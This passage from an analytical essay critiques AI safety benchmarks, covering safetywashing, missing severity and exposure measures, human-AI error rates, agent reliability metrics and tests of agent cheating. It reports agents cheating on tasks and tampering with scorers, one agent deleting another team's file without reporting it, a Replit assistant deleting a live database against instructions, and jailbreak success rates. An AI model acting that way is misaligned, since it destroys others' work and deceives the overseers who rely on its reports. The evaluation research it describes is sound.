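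Ren and colleagues say that when scores on a good test of a safety property rise with capability, the property will probably improve as models do, so researchers should work on something else. That advice is about where extra research would help, whereas a hospital choosing a chatbot needs to know how many of its patients would get a wrong dose. The developer would be safetywashing if it credited the improvement to its safety research when it had only trained a larger model.

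The weapons result supports the same point with a negative correlation. The correlation of −87.5% means that general capability predicts the score about as well as it predicts QuALITY's, but more capable models score lower. This is no reason to reject the test, because more capable models do know more that could help a poisoner, and Ren and colleagues expected the negative sign. They also say that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. A benchmark that awarded points by coin toss would show almost no correlation with capability.

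The figures also depend on which models are compared. A benchmark may rank a tiny model below a huge one and still fail to separate the three or four models a customer is considering. The 26 models date from 2024 or earlier, and a benchmark whose scores followed capability among them may not do so among today's models.

In one case, Ren and colleagues could explain why a score follows capability. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and what happened (1 if it was right, 0 if it was wrong), so lower is better. If model A always says 60% and is right 60% of the time, and model B always says 90% and is right 90% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated. But A's Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and B's is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so B looks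 better calibrated only because it is more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation. Researchers can fix this test by changing the formula, whether or not they consider calibration a safety matter.

### Pass rates without severity or exposure

A test can be independent of capability and still leave out what engineers need to know about safety. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) compared 210 benchmarks with the methods of safety engineering. They took their definition of AI safety from Harding and Kirk-Giannini, so their sample includes tests of bias, privacy and ethics as well as jailbreaks.

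| Feature | Benchmarks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Test only predefined, known risks | 170 | 81% |
| Rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates | 166 | 79% |
| Use isolated, single exchanges with a model | 143 | 68% |
| Base their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Give a principled reason for those levels | 14 | 7% |

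Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indications of a trend. Their 210 benchmarks are not a random sample, because they stopped adding benchmarks when new ones revealed no new patterns. Still, the gap on severity is too wide to be an accident of sampling. A pass or fail rate counts a signal stuck at red and one stuck at green as one failure each. The older taxonomy was meant to prevent this confusion between reliability and safety.

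Pass rates also leave out how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use.

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalence figures from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with a chatbot.

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Harmful answers per million requests |
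|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 0.0079 | 1,201 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 0.0593 | 11,504 |

The paper's main table swaps the refusal rates and results between the last two categories, so violent answers appear about ten times as common as sexual ones, when the reverse is true. The figures here follow the paper's appendix, where the multiplication is correct.

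Although the refusal rates all look respectable, people would encounter sexual content about a thousand times as often as answers about self-harm. But the formula doesn't account for severity, and one answer that encourages a suicidal person may do more harm than thousands of lewd stories.

Yu and colleagues add severity in a second example, which estimates what a medium-sized chatbot service might pay for copyright infringement in a year. GPT-4 Turbo gave in to 0.6% of attempts to make it infringe copyright. About 1% of real requests look like jailbreaks, about 0.2% of complaints about infringement reach a court, and a typical award is $31,591. With 3.65 million requests a year, the expected cost is

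0.006 × 0.01 × 0.002 × 3,650,000 × $31,591 ≈ $14,000.

They round each factor to a power of ten (or half a power) and get about $10,000. The estimate is very rough. They acknowledge that most jailbreaks have nothing to do with copyright, and they use a typical award, although an expected cost requires the average, which a few very large awards would raise. The exercise is useful mainly because it shows how little can be concluded from the 0.6% alone. It is also an odd example of safety, since the company would lose money but nobody's health is at risk.

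### Testing a model or the system around it

Most of these benchmarks test a model alone, although people often use models to check or assist their own work. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) objects to this approach in LabSafety Bench, which tests whether models can recognize laboratory hazards. The benchmark's makers concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy because none exceeded 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. Radpour replies that people miss hazards too, especially when tired, so the important measure is how many hazards both the person and the model miss.

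Suppose a researcher misses 20% of hazards and an AI assistant misses 40%. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%, so adding a mediocre assistant would cut missed hazards by more than half. This result depends largely on the independence assumption, as do the results engineers get when they multiply the failure rates of a system's layers. The table shows what happens to 100 hazards under other assumptions.

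| Assumption | Hazards that slip through, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Mistakes are independent | 8 |
| The AI catches everything the researcher misses | 0 |
| The AI misses everything the researcher misses | 20 |
| Mistakes are independent, but the researcher acts on only half of the AI's warnings | 14 |
| Mistakes are independent, but the researcher relaxes and now misses 50 | 20 |

In two of the five cases, the assistant adds nothing. Radpour calls shared mistakes the most dangerous case but expects them to be uncommon when the AI only advises, because a model does not get tired. However, models learn from what people write, so the chemist and the model may both miss a hazard that chemists seldom write about. Measuring their combined error rate directly is better than multiplying their separate error rates. Radpour cites a medical study in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%.

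The argument also leaves out a concern of the benchmark's makers, who were especially worried about models that design experiments or run them without supervision. In that role, the model has no alert researcher beside it. A model that misses 40% of hazards may be useful to a researcher who is also checking for them, but very bad at running a laboratory by itself.

Yu and colleagues came closer to testing a system in use. Their trial benchmark on American teenagers' mental health combined the quality of chatbots' answers with estimates of how many teenagers use each chatbot, how common each problem is and how serious it is. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused an injury, answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below a "good" standard in 12.5% of cases, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for OpenAI's model.

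Most of that difference comes from popularity, because the calculation assumes that ChatGPT reaches 59% of teenagers and Claude 3%. The larger number would help a health agency decide which company to call first, but it would mislead a parent choosing between the two chatbots. Both figures could be labelled "safety", so readers need to know whether a number describes one conversation or a whole country's use.

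### Safety as a part of reliability

Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI safety is not a model property*, have since worked with Rabanser and others on tests that borrow directly from dependability engineering. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites the 2004 taxonomy and proposes twelve measures in four groups.

- Consistency. Does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task?
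- Robustness. Does it still succeed when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user rephrases the request?
- Predictability. Does its stated confidence match its success?
- Safety. How often does it break the rules, and how bad are the results?

The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web, and τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. Each agent attempted each task five times. In some runs, the researchers made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 20%. Testing with deliberate failures is close to what Avižienis and colleagues meant by a "dependability benchmark".

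Their measure of consistency distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Suppose agent A always succeeds at eight tasks out of ten and always fails at the other two, while agent B succeeds in four out of five attempts at every task. Both have 80% accuracy, but A's consistency is 1 and B's is 0.6² = 0.36. An employer could give A the eight tasks it can do and keep the other two for people, but wouldn't know which of B's results to check.

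Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when given rephrased instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

These measures depart from the older definitions. In the 2004 taxonomy, an agent that fails every time has no reliability. Under the new measures, it is perfectly consistent, and also perfectly predictable if it always predicts its own failure. Rabanser and colleagues say they are offering a way to measure reliability, not formally redefining it, but someone who sees only the overall score could easily miss this.

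They also use the Brier score as their overall measure of predictability, although they describe their twelve measures as independent of accuracy. Ren and colleagues had found that this score correlates closely with accuracy across models. That result came from exam questions, and the correlation may be weaker when agents judge their own work. If it holds for agents too, some of the small improvement in "reliability" is improved accuracy, and reliability has lagged even further behind than they report.

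Rabanser and colleagues' other departure is to make safety one dimension of reliability, whereas Leslie's guide for British public bodies had put reliability under safety. They soften the effect by leaving safety out of the overall reliability score, because an average could hide a rare disaster. But their separate safety score has a similar weakness. It is 1 − P × S, where P is the chance that a task involves a violation and S is the average severity of violations, each rated 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99 (1 − 0.04 × 0.25), the same as an agent that commits a grave one in 1% of tasks. The worst outcome counts only four times as much as the mildest, which is far too narrow a range for catastrophes in the 2004 taxonomy's sense.

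On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is a reliability problem for most airlines. The newest models committed far fewer violations than older ones, so this is also a case where a property called safety really improved along with capability.

An observation by Rabanser and colleagues supports the claim that the grouping distorted evaluation. They say that safety evaluation in machine learning has concentrated on whether models comply with harmful requests or flatter their users, and has largely ignored what happens when an agent fails at a legitimate job. In one of their examples, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Testing whether the assistant refused harmful requests would not have revealed this risk, because the user had not asked for anything harmful.

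### Cheating agents and injury crashes

More recent tests examine what agents do during ordinary work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete their tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score, cheating in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the worst score, 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and describes one of the 25 scenarios. An agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

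Under the 2004 taxonomy, the cheating rate mostly measures reliability, because an agent that cheats has not done the job. It also partly reflects integrity when the agent tampers with the program that scores it, and security when the agent accesses something without permission. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a definition closer to security. It counts an agent as cheating when the agent leaves the scope of its task or does something the rules expressly forbid. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cheating.

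None of these rates measures safety in the dependability sense, since a harmless shortcut and the loss of another team's file both count as one run. Waymo's driverless taxis, by contrast, are usually compared with human drivers by the number of injury crashes per million miles. That rate counts harm to people, and it covers the car, its software and its operators together on real roads. It is a poor measure of reliability, because a taxi that stops and blocks a junction for an hour has failed its passengers but isn't counted unless someone gets hurt.

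The denominators also differ. Miles on public roads come from actual use, whereas Gray Swan's researchers wrote their scenarios to test whether agents would cheat. To forecast cheating from the test rate, an employer would need to know how often agents face a similar temptation in real work. If one task in 50 contained such a temptation, and agents behaved as they do in the test, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat in about one task in 6,250 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in about one in 80.

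Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* fills in some of the missing information about severity. It gathers 3,607 public complaints from users about misbehaving agents, graded by a language model. About 41% involved no real damage, 38% a loss that users could recover from, 17% a significant cost and 3.4% severe or irreversible harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people seldom post about agents that behave well. Without the total number of tasks, the reports also cannot show how often agents misbehave.

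Gray Swan sorts everything it tests into nine risk areas under two headings, "general" and "catastrophic". The table lists these areas alongside the attributes of the 2004 taxonomy, which Gray Swan does not use.

| Risk area | Gray Swan's heading | Closest attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Security | General | Security |
| Data protection | General | Confidentiality |
| Harmful content | General | Security, if a user gets round a restriction |
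| Human–AI interaction | General | None, unless a user comes to grave harm |
| Bias | General | None |
| Chemical; biological | Catastrophic | Security; also safety, if someone uses the answers to cause a catastrophe |
| Harmful manipulation | Catastrophic | None clearly |
| Loss of control | Catastrophic | Reliability and integrity, as far as the cheating test goes |

Gray Swan's headings sort tests by how bad the outcome could be, while the dependability attributes sort them by what the system has lost. Both are reasonable. But because the cheating test is under "loss of control", an agent that deletes a colleague's file appears under the same heading as one that helps with a biological weapon. Cheating may well be an early sign of worse behaviour, which would justify the placement, but the test's percentage still measures only acts like deleting the file.

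The chemical and biological tests are easier to interpret, as long as they are read as tests of security. They measure the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, which is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. The tests don't estimate how many people would try, or how many of those could build a weapon with what they learned.

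Tests can be grouped under a broad name without combining their results into one score. Gray Swan, for example, publishes a separate result for each test. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material they read, but they cheated more than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A single safety score would not have shown that difference.

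### Which faults come from the name

If the merged term caused a fault, more specific names should reduce it. The table applies this test to the main problems.

| Fault | Example | Would a more specific name help? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting accuracy as safety | The answerable half of BBQ | Yes, because "reading comprehension" would not pass for safety |
| Giving one score for unlike harms | HarmBench's single success rate for attacks on many subjects, including copyright | Yes, if each subject got its own score |
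| Ignoring severity | 174 of Yu and colleagues' 210 benchmarks | Partly, because the result would claim less |
| Wrong answers in the key | 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench | No |
| Agents that look up the solution | SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming | No |

Wrong answer keys can distort safety results regardless of how researchers define "safety". When Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 faulty tasks, the agents' scores for accuracy, predictability and safety generally rose. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. NIST describes how agents in tests of ordinary ability can find solutions by looking up information they would not have in a realistic setting. Researchers outside safety also report one number from a single run.

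It is harder to say whether the grouping is responsible for the missing severity scales. Safety researchers seem to have inherited their format from benchmarks such as mathematics tests, which don't need to grade wrong answers by how much harm they would cause. That explains why the scales are missing, but their absence matters because the word "safety" leads readers to expect information about harm.

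The evidence that the name itself misled anyone is weaker. The BBQ case is the best example, but it could also be explained by a company's obvious interest in publishing a flattering score under whatever heading looks good. Ren and colleagues list three sources of safetywashing: public relations, researchers seeking grants, and the tendency to count anything a safety team produces as safety research. They do not measure how common any of these is.

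Yu and colleagues have published their classification of all 210 benchmarks, so someone could check more directly by comparing benchmarks presented as safety tests with those that name a particular harm, such as bias or leaks of private data, and adjusting for age and subject. If the safety tests more often left their harms undefined or ungraded, that would be evidence against the broad term. If both groups were equally vague, the problem would lie in benchmarking generally. A specific title is probably not enough, since Rabanser and colleagues put "reliability" in the title of their paper on agents and still counted a wrong refund as a safety violation.
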